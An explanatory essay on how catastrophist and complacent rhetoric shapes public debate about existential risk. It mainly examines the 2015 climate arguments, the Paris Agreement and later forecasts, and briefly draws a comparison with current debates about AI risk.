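# Catastrophism and complacency in public debate about existential risk from technology

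## The two ways of talking about large risks, and the charge against both

Catastrophism and complacency are two ways of misdescribing a serious danger. Catastrophism means presenting a risk as near-certain, total and imminent when the speaker's evidence does not support that. Complacency means treating a serious risk as negligible, distant or self-correcting, also without enough evidence, and it includes both calling the danger a hoax and never thinking about it. Both words are used in debates about climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Several writers on these subjects think the two habits together leave practical measures with too little attention, support or political room.

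This complaint is called "crowding out" for short. A practical response here means a specific measure, such as raising a sea wall by a metre, that lowers a risk at a stated cost and that people can adopt even if they disagree about how large the risk is. "Rethinking our relationship with nature" is too vague to count.

The largest dangers in these arguments are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes him on outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or cut off its potential. A war that killed a billion people would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt.

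Everyday usage is looser than Bostrom's definition, and the difference causes disputes. *War of Words* (Joubert, 2020) describes one over a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Anton Cartwright, a South African economist who co-wrote the report, wanted it to name an "existential" threat as one possible outcome because a lot of people may die. Many of his co-authors answered that nobody knew how many, and that forgoing development would lead to deaths too. The report used the term only in a footnote recording that the authors could not agree on what it meant. Cartwright was hardly exaggerating the facts. He was using the word in its ordinary sense, though his reason does not meet Bostrom's definition, since even a very large death toll is not extinction.

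### Alarming and alarmist

People who warn of disaster have long been accused of making it up. Nerlich (2013) traces the public argument about global warming to 1988 and finds that talk of "alarmism" appeared almost as soon as the warnings did. The label is old and easy to use, so it needs a test for when it is deserved, or people will apply it to anyone with bad news.

In *The new climate discourse* (2008), James Risbey, a climatologist at the Australian science agency CSIRO, distinguished alarming warnings, which report frightening facts, from alarmist ones, which exaggerate the facts. He was answering Mike Hulme, a British climate scientist who had complained in 2006 that campaigners were abandoning the careful language of science. Risbey took six of the disputed terms ("catastrophic", "rapid", "urgent", "irreversible", "chaotic" and "worse than previously thought"), gave each its ordinary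 meaning, and asked whether the published science was consistent with it, inconsistent, or ambiguous.

His treatment of "urgent" shows how the test works. Risbey proposed that a decision is urgent when the time left to act has shrunk to roughly the time that acting takes. Rebuilding an energy system takes decades. Greenland's melting ice would raise the sea over centuries, but the time to prevent this runs out once enough warming to melt the ice becomes unavoidable. That date comes much earlier, because the oceans warm slowly after the gases are in the air and power stations last a long time once built. Risbey thought it might be only decades away, so he judged the word fair.

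He also accepted "catastrophic", provided the ice sheets broke up within a few centuries. He called the word ambiguous and said people would have time to adapt if the breakup took several thousand years. He was least sure of "chaotic", which he granted might sound overdone when the pace of sea-level rise was so uncertain. He judged the six terms together to be consistent with the science.

Risbey admitted that his grading was subjective, and he told readers at the outset which side he was on. Someone else might grade the same six words differently, and new findings about ice could change the grades. His method of comparing the word with the evidence before calling the speaker an alarmist is more durable than the grades themselves. A calm tone doesn't prove accuracy either. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that a norm of restraint leads many scientists towards conclusions that are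 "understated rather than overstated". If they are right, scientists may already have toned down an official finding that still sounds frightening.

The same test applies to people who think a risk is small. New Humanist reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the chance of AI destroying humanity below that of an asteroid strike, well under 1 per cent, while a credentialed minority believes that AI far beyond human ability could soon end the species. Whether someone with either view is complacent or a catastrophist depends on what their estimate rests on and whether they claim more confidence than those grounds support. The magazine remarks on "how certain everyone sounds, even as they disagree entirely", and that certainty is more likely to be at fault than the estimates themselves.

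### Four things to disagree about

The question "How big is the risk?" combines four questions: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come, and whether anyone can do anything about it. A speaker who is measured about three of them can still be extreme about the fourth.

To illustrate the errors, suppose engineers inspect an old dam above a town of 5,000 people. They estimate a 2 per cent chance that it will fail in the next twenty years, expect a failure to drown about 500 people, and say a new spillway would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent.

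| Question | What the engineers found | Exaggerating | Minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely? | 2 per cent over twenty years | "That dam is going to fail." | "It has stood for ninety years, so it will stand for ninety more." |
| How bad? | About 500 deaths | "Nobody in the valley will get out alive." | "A few cellars will get wet." |
| How soon? | Any year of the twenty | "We won't see another spring." | "That's one for our grandchildren." |
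| Can anyone do anything? | A spillway removes nine-tenths of the risk | "It's too late to save it." | "It will settle by itself if we leave it alone." |

A little arithmetic shows why "too late" belongs with the dismissals as far as action goes. Write *p*₀ for the chance of disaster if the town does nothing, *p*₁ for the chance if it builds the spillway, and *L* for the loss. The expected benefit of building is

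(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*,

which here is (0.02 − 0.002) × 500, or nine lives. Someone who dismisses the danger sets *p*₀ or *L* at about zero, and the benefit vanishes. A fatalist may set *p*₀ at 100 per cent, but sets *p*₁ at 100 per cent as well, and the benefit vanishes again. The two could sit at opposite ends of a television studio and vote the same way on the spillway.

Exaggeration without fatalism leads to overreaction rather than inaction. A resident who believes that the dam is sure to fail, and that a spillway would save it, will pay far too much for one. Catastrophism paralyses listeners only if they also conclude that nothing can be done, either because the speaker says so or because they infer it from the size of the threat. Much of the charge against catastrophism therefore depends on whether people do make that inference, which is a question about psychology.

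### The charge

One early and influential version of the charge concerns climate change. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning British think tank, commissioned a study of how people in Britain talked about it. *Warm Words* (Ereaut and Segnit, 2006) sorted this talk into ten "repertoires", or ready-made ways of describing and judging an issue. Ereaut and Segnit read some 600 newspaper and magazine articles, about 70 advertisements and broadcast clips, and 20 websites, gathered over three months in late 2005 and early 2006.

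The alarmist repertoire appeared everywhere, from the broadsheets to *Take a Break*. It used a vocabulary of doom and images from disaster films, and it stressed acceleration and points of no return. Ereaut and Segnit called it "ultimately paralysing", because a problem on that scale seems to leave the reader nothing to do. They added that its resemblance to Hollywood films makes it unreal and even secretly enjoyable, "a form of 'climate porn'". Gavin (2006) complained in *The missing repertoire*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that this phrase drew most of the press attention. Ereaut and Segnit were no less critical of the dismissive repertoires. One of these, which they named "settlerdom", sets a "sane majority" against the "doom-mongers" and appeals to common sense, so scientific argument has little effect on it.

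In the *Warm Words* sample, alarmism's chief rival was a practical repertoire, "small actions", which told people to fill the kettle sensibly and turn down the thermostat. This does not quite fit the usual picture of two shouting camps with nothing between them. Practical advice was plentiful, but Ereaut and Segnit thought it was dull and looked absurd beside the apocalypse, as in headlines of the type "20 things you can do to save the planet from destruction". The *Daily Express* exploited the mismatch by running a news item on kettles as a "new threat to the planet" alongside an editorial mocking the idea.

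The study is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Two analysts interpreted texts without counting them and observed no readers, so "paralysing" is their inference from the language. They also sorted statements by style without checking whether they were true, which is Risbey's main objection. In his view, they had classed every severe description of climate change as alarmism, including accurate ones. He described another way of talking that the study left out, in which the danger is grave, there is still time to avert the worst, and the response has to go far beyond small household actions.

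They proposed to stop arguing about the science in popular communications and instead sell climate-friendly habits like a brand, presenting the public as "ordinary heroes". The practical measures they wanted to draw attention to were therefore mostly household ones, whereas later critics who call for practical measures usually mean public policy.

Stephen Jackson made a different complaint ten years later, in openDemocracy's *Catastrophism is as much an obstacle to addressing climate change as denial*. He began with the word "denial", which had once meant rejecting the science. By 2016 writers were also applying it to people who accepted the science but did little about it, on the theory that they were suppressing a fear that would otherwise make them act. Jackson thought this usage reflected a belief that spreading facts and dread widely enough would bring everyone to agree on what to do.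 He quoted a former UN official's hope that a coming IPCC report would "scare the wits out of everyone" and so create political momentum. He objected that the groups sounding the alarm want very different things. Anxiety does produce political responses, he wrote, but "in remarkably different ways". Jackson thus expected frightened people to act without agreeing, whereas Ereaut and Segnit, in *Warm Words*, expected them to do nothing.

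The most recent version of this argument is about AI. Oren Cass, an American conservative policy writer, opens *How to Worry About AI*, published in the magazine *Commonplace* in September 2026, with the line "Catastrophism abhors a vacuum." He argues that alarm about AI has replaced alarm about the climate as the latter has quietened, and he finds the echoes of 2015 "eerie", including the papal encyclical and the calls for global coordination. He says plainly that neither risk is a hoax, but argues that in both cases a "pitched battle between catastrophism and complacency" has crowded out pragmatism, the unheroic muddling through by which people usually cope. He recommends applying to AI the lessons of his approach to climate policy, which was to accept the physical science but reject the badly built chains of cause and effect that lead from it to the end of the world.

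Cass also raises the best objection to his own position. He writes that he may habitually reject any prediction of cataclysm and then build elaborate reasons why things are not so bad, which "would serve me poorly if cataclysm were indeed imminent". Such a habit would give the right answer in most years but fail when a cataclysm was coming. The analogy also holds only if the climate warnings of 2015 were overdrawn and the dangers of AI resemble those of a warming planet closely enough for the same lessons to apply. A reader can doubt both conditions and still accept his description of the shouting match.

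### Three claims inside the charge

Crowding out, then, is several claims under one name, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Ereaut and Segnit claim that extreme messages paralyse or repel the people who hear them. Paralysed listeners believe the message and give up, while repelled listeners stop believing it. Researchers can test for either effect by giving some people a frightening message and others a calmer one, then comparing what they think and do. They also have to vary the remedy offered, because Risbey, who agreed with Hulme that fear alone is a poor motive, held that people respond when a warning comes with a credible, effective and fair way of reducing the threat.

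Another complaint is that talk of catastrophe takes attention from nearer problems. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that believing those who say AI could kill us means missing risks such as economic and social upheaval. The critics cited by New Humanist name job losses and environmental damage. The complaint assumes that attention is so limited that one worry can gain it only at another's expense. If so, concern, news coverage or funding for the nearer problems should fall, or grow more slowly than it otherwise would, as talk of extinction rises. The complaint also fits awkwardly with the idea that extreme messages repel people, since listeners who ignore those messages still have attention for other problems.

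The remaining claim is that extreme talk narrows the range of policies people consider. Bjørn Lomborg, a long-standing critic of climate spending, made it in the headline of a 2017 article in The Australian, *How alarmist rhetoric warps climate policy*. Cass's point about missing pragmatism supports this claim. Jackson's complaint also fits, loosely, because people who expect fear to settle what should happen have little reason to argue over the options. The evidence would come from the legislative record: which measures lawmakers proposed, which they dropped, and what reasons they gave.

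All three claims have a counterpart for complacency. Reassurance may make people less watchful, a fashionable dismissal may draw attention away from a subject, and a government that calls a danger a hoax can rule out every measure against it. Critics of the two extremes spend less time on the charge against complacency, perhaps because it looks obvious. It needs testing too, since someone who thinks a risk is small may still vote for a cheap precaution.

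A rival explanation for any stalled measure is that somebody powerful did not want it. In Joubert's discussion of why the world had done so little about climate change, Risbey gave scientists' moderate language only a small share of the blame. He thought the main cause was constant lobbying by corporations and large political players.

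## How climate change was argued about in 2015, and how the claims have held up

The argument about AI reminds Cass of 2015 because governments spent that year preparing for a climate conference in Paris, and scientists, campaigners, politicians and Pope Francis all tried to influence them. We can now check many of the claims made that year against the temperatures, emissions and energy prices that followed. The year also poses a problem for the charge of crowding out, since it ended with nearly 200 countries adopting a climate agreement.

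### The warnings

On 22 January 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, moved its Doomsday Clock from five minutes to midnight to three. The Clock is a drawing that first appeared on the journal's cover in 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe, and a board of scientists sets the time each year. The board had counted climate change among the dangers since 2007. "This is about doomsday," the Bulletin's executive director, Kennette Benedict, said at the announcement (Borenstein 2015, *Atomic Scientists*, Associated Press).

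*Three Minutes and Counting*, the board's formal statement by Eden, Rosner and colleagues, called climate change and nuclear weapons "undeniable threats to the continued existence of humanity" and the probability of global catastrophe "very high". It did not give a numerical probability or a date. Its main climate figure, from the IPCC, was that the world would warm by 3 to 8 degrees Celsius by 2100 without urgent action.

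In 2014 the IPCC published two ranges for warming in its scenarios without new climate policy. The narrow range, 3.7 to 4.8 degrees, was based on the middle estimate of how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The wide range, 2.5 to 7.8 degrees, included the possibility that the climate is much less or much more sensitive than that. The board rounded the wide range and left out the narrow one, which made 8 degrees look like an ordinary result of doing nothing.

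The board was fairly optimistic about the remedy, writing that catastrophe was not inevitable and that the world had the technology to avoid it at acceptable cost. In *To turn back the Doomsday Clock, stop dallying on climate change*, board member Kartha (2015) put that cost at 0.06 percentage points of economic growth a year, so that a world economy due to double in 25 years would take 26. Few people who saw the Clock on the news would have learned of this estimate.

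Other scientists thought the Clock was too gloomy. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, told Borenstein that he expected humanity to "muddle through" with a mix of international cooperation and national policy, as it had with nuclear weapons. Richard Somerville, who sat on the board, conceded that climate change was less all-or-nothing than nuclear war.

Two days before the Clock moved, Barack Obama told Congress that no challenge "poses a greater threat to future generations than climate change". His evidence, excerpted in the UN climate secretariat's notice *President Obama* (UNFCCC, 2015), was that 14 of the 15 warmest years on record had fallen in the new century. This shows that the planet was warming, but not that warming was a greater threat than nuclear war or pandemics, with which he did not compare it. Climate change also did not dominate the speech, *State of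 the Union Address* (Obama, 2015), which opened with terrorism, two wars and the recovery from recession.

The most consequential scientific warning came in July from James Hansen, a former NASA climatologist whose 1988 testimony to Congress had helped make global warming a public issue. In *Ice melt, sea level rise and superstorms*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2015) proposed that ice sheets touching a warming ocean melt at an accelerating rate. Fresh meltwater is lighter than seawater, so it spreads over the surface and traps heat below. That heat melts the floating ice shelves from underneath, which adds more fresh water. They calculated that if the rate of ice loss doubled every 10, 20 or 40 years, the sea would rise by several metres in about 50, 100 or 200 years respectively.

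After a century, ice loss is 1,024 times as fast if it doubles every ten years, but less than six times as fast if it doubles every forty. Recent melting fitted the short end of that range, but the measurements covered only a couple of decades. Hansen's team also drew on the Eemian, a warm period about 120,000 years ago, when the world was less than a degree warmer than in 2015 and the sea rose 5 to 9 metres above its present level. There is less geological evidence of how fast it rose. The team cited probable rises of about a metre a century, and one set of Mexican corals that suggested 2 to 3 metres within several decades.

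Hansen (2015) was firmer in a commentary for general readers, *Darn!! Sea Level Disaster Ahead! In 200-900 Years. When??* He concluded that continued high emissions would bring a rise of several metres "this century" and make it foolish to build on coastlines. The IPCC's likely range for its highest scenario was 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. Hansen thought that range misled policymakers, because the models behind it left out some of the ways ice can collapse. He blamed "scientific reticence", much the same restraint that Brysse and colleagues had described.

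Hansen was open about releasing the paper before peer review, partly to give sea level more prominence before Paris. Its title stated that 2 degrees of warming "is highly dangerous". In the reviewed version of *Ice melt*, published in March, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2016) changed the phrase to "could be dangerous" and conceded in the new abstract that the record of melting was too short to confirm the pattern. The hypothesis was alarming in Risbey's sense, and legitimate, but Hansen's public confidence about the present century went beyond what the paper could support. He too had a remedy, a rising fee on carbon with the money returned to the public in equal shares, and he still thought the damage could be kept moderate.

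Outright despair was rarer. The best-known example that year was an *Esquire* profile, "When the End of Human Civilization Is Your Day Job" (Richardson, 2015), which described the gloom among climate scientists. It opened with Jason Box, an American glaciologist in Denmark known for tweeting that if even a small fraction of the carbon in the Arctic sea floor escaped, "we're f'd". The host of a WUWM radio interview with Richardson, *Amid Stark Realities, How Do Climate Scientists 'Stay Positive?'* (2015), considered Box the gloomiest scientist in the piece.

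Other people worried about climate change objected at once. In *Esquire Falls into the Despondency Trap*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Huertas (2015) noted that Box's sentence was conditional but that most readers would wrongly take it to mean their actions didn't matter. Slate's *Bug-Out Scenarios* (2015) carried a similar reply from the climatologist Michael Mann, who stressed that it wasn't too late. The sharpest retort was in the profile itself, in a passage that the blog Desdemona Despair reposted. A scientist who fully expected the glaciers to melt asked what use it was to announce doom, since "it doesn't incentivize anybody to do anything".

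As the Paris conference approached, people began to describe it as the last opportunity. In *Le catastrophisme écologique contre la démocratie*, Chollet and Felli (2015) quote Prince Charles as saying that the next eighteen months were probably the last effective window for escaping the "last chance saloon". In November the council of Pugwash (2015), a scientists' disarmament movement, wrote of "existential challenges" for generations not yet born. When last-chance deadlines pass, people tend to set new ones.

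### The dismissals

On 26 February James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, took a snowball out of a plastic bag on the Senate floor. He said people kept calling 2014 the warmest year on record, yet it was "very, very cold out". He tossed the snowball while arguing against "the hysteria on global warming" (Washington Times, 2015). His argument was complacent because, as Scientific American's *Climate Skeptic Senator Burned after Snowball Stunt* pointed out, winter snow in Washington is no guide to the planet's average temperature.

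A better argument concerned the "pause". Surface temperatures had risen slowly since 1998, and the IPCC itself had put the trend from 1998 to 2012 at 0.05 degrees a decade, less than half the rate since 1951. The slowdown was a real puzzle, though it depended partly on the starting date, because a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had made 1998 exceptionally hot. In June 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at the US weather and ocean agency published a paper in *Science* that adjusted the temperature record for the switch from ships' thermometers to buoys, and most of the slowdown disappeared from their figures. Other climate scientists replied that some of the slowdown was real and came from natural swings in the ocean, but none of them thought that warming had stopped.

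Ted Cruz, a presidential candidate in 2015, told a television host that March that satellites had shown no warming for seventeen years. Satellites infer the temperature of the air well above the ground, where El Niño has a larger effect, so starting the series in 1998, a strong El Niño year, especially favored his claim. The group that produced the data later corrected for drift in the satellites' orbits and found considerably faster warming.

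Marco Rubio made a different argument in a Republican debate that September. "America is not a planet," he said, and American rules would eliminate jobs without changing the climate. His claim was about whether anything could be done, so a voter could accept all the science and still agree with him. He was partly right, because no single country could solve the problem alone. Donald Trump said he didn't believe in man-made warming.

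Presidential candidates exaggerated too. When asked in October to name the greatest threat to national security, Bernie Sanders chose climate change and said the planet people left to their grandchildren might well not be habitable. None of the IPCC's scenarios supported this claim for the planet as a whole.

Voters were divided in much the same way. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 68 per cent of Democrats called climate change a very serious problem, against 20 per cent of Republicans. The gap was narrower on whether the United States should limit its emissions as part of an international agreement, which about half of Republicans and roughly four in five Democrats supported. Many Republicans therefore supported limits without thinking the problem very serious. Decades of efforts by fossil-fuel companies to spread doubt had evidently not eliminated this middle position.

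### Three third ways, and a dilemma

Several writers in 2015 attacked both camps, though they defined the middle ground differently. The most widely read was Pope Francis, whose encyclical *Laudato Si'* was released in June. Paragraph 60 describes two extremes. One is the faith that new technology will solve ecological problems without any need for ethics or deep change. The other is the view that human beings are nothing more than a threat and that there should be fewer of them. Francis looked for workable futures between the two.

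The two extremes Francis describes only partly overlap with complacency and catastrophism. Trust in technology can be complacent, but the other extreme is a view of humanity's worth, which a person could hold without expecting disaster. Francis did not object to alarm as such. Later in the encyclical, he writes that people can no longer meet doomsday predictions "with irony or disdain".

*An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, which eighteen scholars and campaigners published in April, came close to the first of his extremes. They argued that people could spare nature by depending on it less, through denser cities, more intensive farming and abundant clean energy. They doubted that most renewable sources, with the exception of highly efficient solar cells, could grow large enough, and they put much of their hope in advanced nuclear power. They called climate change a serious risk but treated it as fundamentally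 a technological challenge. A reader of Francis would object that this neglected ethics. The ecomodernists could reply that changing everyone's values would take longer than making electricity cheap.

Chollet and Felli, writing from the left, accepted that the crisis was grave but complained that talk of catastrophe was bad for democracy. They argued that if there are only months left to save the species, there is no time to debate who should pay. They noted that about 300,000 people had marched in New York in 2014, and that it was hard to make out a common demand beyond saving the planet. They also complained that such talk puts the blame on individual consumers. Their best example is a 2015 UN campaign for small green gestures, such as flying with an electronic ticket instead of a paper one.

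In the London Review of Books in September 2015, the political theorist David Runciman set out a dilemma. If the action needed is presented as being as large as the problem, "people will give up"; if it is played down, "they won't try hard enough". He was reviewing two economists who both accepted that the matter was urgent. Nicholas Stern wanted governments to stress side benefits such as clean air and innovation. He put the extra investment at around 2 per cent of national income, which would delay reaching a given level of consumption from 2050 to 2051. Dieter Helm thought this misleading. He pointed out that Britain's carbon production had fallen by 15 per cent between 1990 and 2005, while the carbon in what it consumed, much of it from Chinese factories, had risen by 19 per cent. He argued that only a carbon price high enough to hurt would change that. Pragmatists were part of the debate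 in 2015, but they agreed on little beyond the need to act.

### Boisvert's case against the Clock

The fullest argument that doomsday talk obstructs policy came from the Breakthrough Institute, the Californian think tank most closely associated with the ecomodernists. In *Fear and Time*, Boisvert accepted that the Doomsday Clock suited nuclear war, a single overwhelming danger that people could simply want to abolish. Climate change, he wrote, unfolds over decades and involves choices "between better and worse". He argued that many of the technologies that might help carry their own risks, and that anyone who treats every risk as infinite cannot compare them and will end up rejecting all of these technologies.

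The formula from the dam shows why. Suppose a programme of nuclear reactors would cut the chance of ruinous warming by 0.01 and add a 0.00001 chance of a terrible accident. Write *L*ᵥ for the loss from the warming and *L*ₐ for the loss from the accident. The programme is worth having, construction costs aside, if

0.01 × *L*ᵥ > 0.00001 × *L*ₐ,

that is, unless the accident would be more than a thousand times as bad as the warming. Now call both losses infinite. Each side of the inequality is then infinite, and the comparison has no answer. Boisvert's logic is sound. What needs testing is whether the people who sounded the alarm reasoned in this way.

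Benedict called nuclear power "the most dangerous [technology] on earth" in a column that went on to invite a calm public discussion of where to put new plants. The 2015 Clock statement is slightly muddled in the same way. In it, Eden and colleagues credited reactors with avoiding about half a billion tonnes of carbon emissions a year, but declined to take a position on building more because "reasonable people can disagree".

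Hansen is the obvious counterexample. He was more frightened of climate change than almost anyone on the Bulletin's board, on which he had once served, and that fear led him to advocate publicly for nuclear power. In December he and three other climate scientists held a press conference in Paris to argue for it. Boisvert cites Hansen's support for reactors with approval but does not seem to notice that it complicates the argument. A person who thinks one danger enormous has a strong reason to accept a smaller one to escape it. The obstacle to doing so is treating every danger as enormous, which is a narrower fault than alarm.

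Germany is a better case for Runciman. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the German government sped up the closure of its reactors, and his review described the result as a short-term return to fossil fuels. But fear of radiation drove that decision, and German politicians who took climate change more seriously would have had more reason to keep the plants open.

Boisvert's other leading example was biology. He regretted that alarm had led the White House in October 2014 to halt funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Officials lifted the halt in 2017, so alarm did stop practical work for three years, though people still dispute whether the work was worth its risk. He was also sure that genetic engineers were unlikely to invent anything worse than known diseases. In December 2024 scientists from nine countries asked colleagues not to create "mirror life", bacteria built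 from mirror-image molecules that might evade natural defences everywhere. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists mirror life as a potentially existential threat. No one has built such a cell, and it may never work, but Boisvert based his reassurance on how hard it is to improve on natural germs, which would not cover an organism of a kind that has never existed in nature.

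### What the Paris Agreement did and left undone

On 12 December 2015 the conference adopted an agreement to hold warming "well below" 2 degrees above the pre-industrial level and to try for 1.5. Each country sets its own emissions target, submits a new, stronger one every five years, and reports on its progress. The countries also review their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023. The agreement relies on publicity and mutual pressure because it contains no penalty for a country that misses its target or sets a weak one.

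The first pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement fell well short of its goal. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), if countries kept their pledges but did no more, by 2030 they would have used up three-quarters of the carbon that the world could emit while keeping warming within 2°C. The agreement doesn't mention fossil fuels or set a carbon price, and the climate scientist James Hansen called it a fraud. The Bulletin's board welcomed the agreement but left the Doomsday Clock at three minutes to midnight.

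In a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Saffron O'Neill and colleagues sorted British and American coverage of the IPCC's then-latest reports, in newspapers, on television and on Twitter, into ten frames. These included disaster and uncertain science, but also settled science, political struggle, economics and opportunity. The coverage was therefore more varied than a loud argument between two camps. Counting frames cannot show what audiences remembered, or what editors would have printed if the loudest arguments had been absent.

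The decisions made at the time are more telling, and the clearest losses came from dismissal of the problem. Before the Paris conference John Kerry, the US secretary of state, ruled out legally binding targets because he knew the Senate would never ratify them. On the last day the agreement nearly failed because one clause said that rich countries "shall" cut emissions, which would have made the cuts binding, and the Americans needed it to say "should". The Senate was not the only reason for the weaker form, since India and China did not want binding targets either. At home, Obama's Clean Power Plan, which set limits on power stations, was constantly attacked. In early 2016 Inhofe filed an amendment to delay it, according to *Will McConnell Swallow Inhofe's Climate Denial Bait?*, a post by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed him. The Supreme Court suspended the plan that February, and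 it never took effect.

It is much harder to find a measure that failed that year because of *alarm*. Hansen's team came closest to narrowing the options when they wrote that relying on adaptation to a sea several metres higher would be "unacceptable to most of humanity". Yet practical steps went ahead alongside the grand ones. At the opening of the conference, twenty countries promised to double their public spending on clean-energy research over five years. Six days after it closed, a Republican Congress extended the tax credits for wind and solar power in a budget deal that also lifted the ban on exporting American crude oil. The deal passed even though few of the legislators who voted for it agreed about the climate.

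The events of 2015 rule out the strong claim that catastrophism and complacency leave no room for practical action. They don't show whether catastrophism did harm. A calmer year might have produced a stronger Paris Agreement, or public fear might have been the only reason there was an agreement at all.

### The forecasts after ten years

Of the claims that dismissed climate change, the claim that warming had paused has held up worst. Every year since 2014 has been warmer than 1998. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest years on record, and that 2024 was about 1.55 degrees warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that 2025 was similar. In 2015, warming had only just passed 1 degree. The Paris goals refer to averages over decades, so one hot year does not breach them, but warming is now close to 1.5 degrees.

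Projections of *future* warming have moved the other way. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual report on the gap between what countries promise and what their goals require.

| Published | Assumption | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2014 | No new climate policy, middle estimate of the climate's response | 3.7–4.8 °C |
| UNEP, 2015 | Countries keep their first Paris pledges | 3–3.5 °C |
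| UNEP, 2025 | Countries continue their existing policies | 2.8 °C |
| UNEP, 2025 | Countries keep their current pledges | 2.3–2.5 °C |

The two rows on pledges are the fairest comparison, and they differ by about a degree. UNEP chooses each figure so that the world has roughly a two-in-three chance of staying below it, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. UNEP cautioned in 2025 that about a tenth of a degree of the latest improvement came from a change of method, and that the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another tenth.

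In 2016, the Bulletin's board wrote that the Paris agreement would take the world off its path of exponentially growing emissions. That is roughly what happened, though slowly. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown more slowly than in the decade before, but reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.

Almost everyone underestimated how far the cost of solar and wind power would fall. The International Renewable Energy Agency puts the average cost of electricity from new large solar farms at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, a tenth of its level in 2010, and that of onshore wind at 3.4 cents, a fall of about 70 per cent. The ecomodernists were right that cheap clean power would do more than exhortation. But they expected it to require a new generation of solar cells and reactors. Instead, ordinary silicon panels and wind turbines grew, while nuclear power's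 share of the world's electricity slipped from just over a tenth to about 9 per cent. Rubio's argument has also weakened, because a country that makes solar panels cheaper lowers the cost of cutting emissions everywhere else.

It is too early to tell whether Hansen's sea level forecast was right. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, slightly more than its previous estimate. It also said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand the ice well enough. This brought the IPCC closer to Hansen's view, but still far from his conclusion. His forecast also assumed continued high emissions, so if emissions fall, it may remain untested at the end of the century.

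The Clock's settings cannot be scored for accuracy, because the board has never said what probability a minute represents. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis, as Boisvert noted, and at three in 2015. In January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds, the closest to midnight it had ever been.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

Much of the frightening research of the 2010s used a scenario called RCP8.5. It was one of four "representative concentration pathways", paths that greenhouse gases might follow, which climate modellers agreed on so that they could compare results. The 8.5 is the extra energy that the gases would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Under this scenario, carbon dioxide in the air would reach 936 parts per million, against about 400 in 2015, and the world would warm by nearly 5 degrees.

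RCP8.5 was designed as a high-end case, near the top of the published scenarios in which governments adopt no climate policy. Researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual", as though it were the expected result of continuing as before. Hansen used the phrase for it in 2015. There was some basis for the label, because the IPCC had placed the range of no-policy futures between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, but RCP8.5 was the top of that range and so a poor guide to the middle.

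In *Nature* in 2020, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. In that scenario, the world burns about five times as much coal by the end of the century, but coal use had already levelled off. They thought existing policies pointed to about 3 degrees of warming. They still considered the scenario useful for testing extreme risks, partly because warming might release more carbon from soils and permafrost than models allow. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 to within about 1 per cent, and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Both can be right, because the emissions pathways hardly differ in their first decades and RCP8.5's large increase in coal use comes later.

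People disagree more fiercely about why the outlook improved. If policy lowered the projections, the warnings worked and look exaggerated only because people acted on them. If the high baseline was never realistic, the improvement is partly the correction of a mistake. Ted Nordhaus, an ecomodernist and a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, takes the second view in the institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*. In a 2007 book, he predicted the collapse of the Amazon and wars over food and water. He now calls this "hyperbole" and says that 5 degrees of warming by 2100 was no more plausible then than it is today. He argues that such scenarios combined fast population growth, fast economic growth and slow technical change, which could not have continued together because rich societies have fewer children and invent more.

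That argument is good, but it doesn't apply to the scenarios people used. The scenario behind RCP8.5 assumed a large population and slow technical change, but also slow income growth. A later scenario with the same level of warming assumed fast income growth, but with a small population and rapid technical change. Nordhaus has a stronger argument about coal. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the high scenarios relied on outdated and inflated estimates of how much coal people could ever mine. If they are right, the scenarios were flawed from the beginning.

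He also cites Hausfather and Peters as having shown that the baseline was never plausible, but they wrote that it became increasingly implausible with every passing year. In the 2000s China was building coal plants rapidly and, as Eden and colleagues noted, emissions rose faster than in any of the preceding decades. A forecaster in 2007 who expected that trend to continue was wrong but not foolish. Scientists commonly feared four degrees of warming before the Paris Agreement, according to a 2014 review in the London Review of Books. Emissions growth later slowed largely because wind and solar power became cheap, which governments helped bring about through German subsidies for buyers and Chinese support for factories.

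Nordhaus answers that the energy system decarbonized no faster in the 35 years after climate change became a global concern than in the 35 years before, and "by some measure" more slowly. If he is right, alarm about climate change achieved little. But the earlier period included the major switch from coal to oil and gas and the construction of most of the world's nuclear reactors, and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened in the later period without climate policy.

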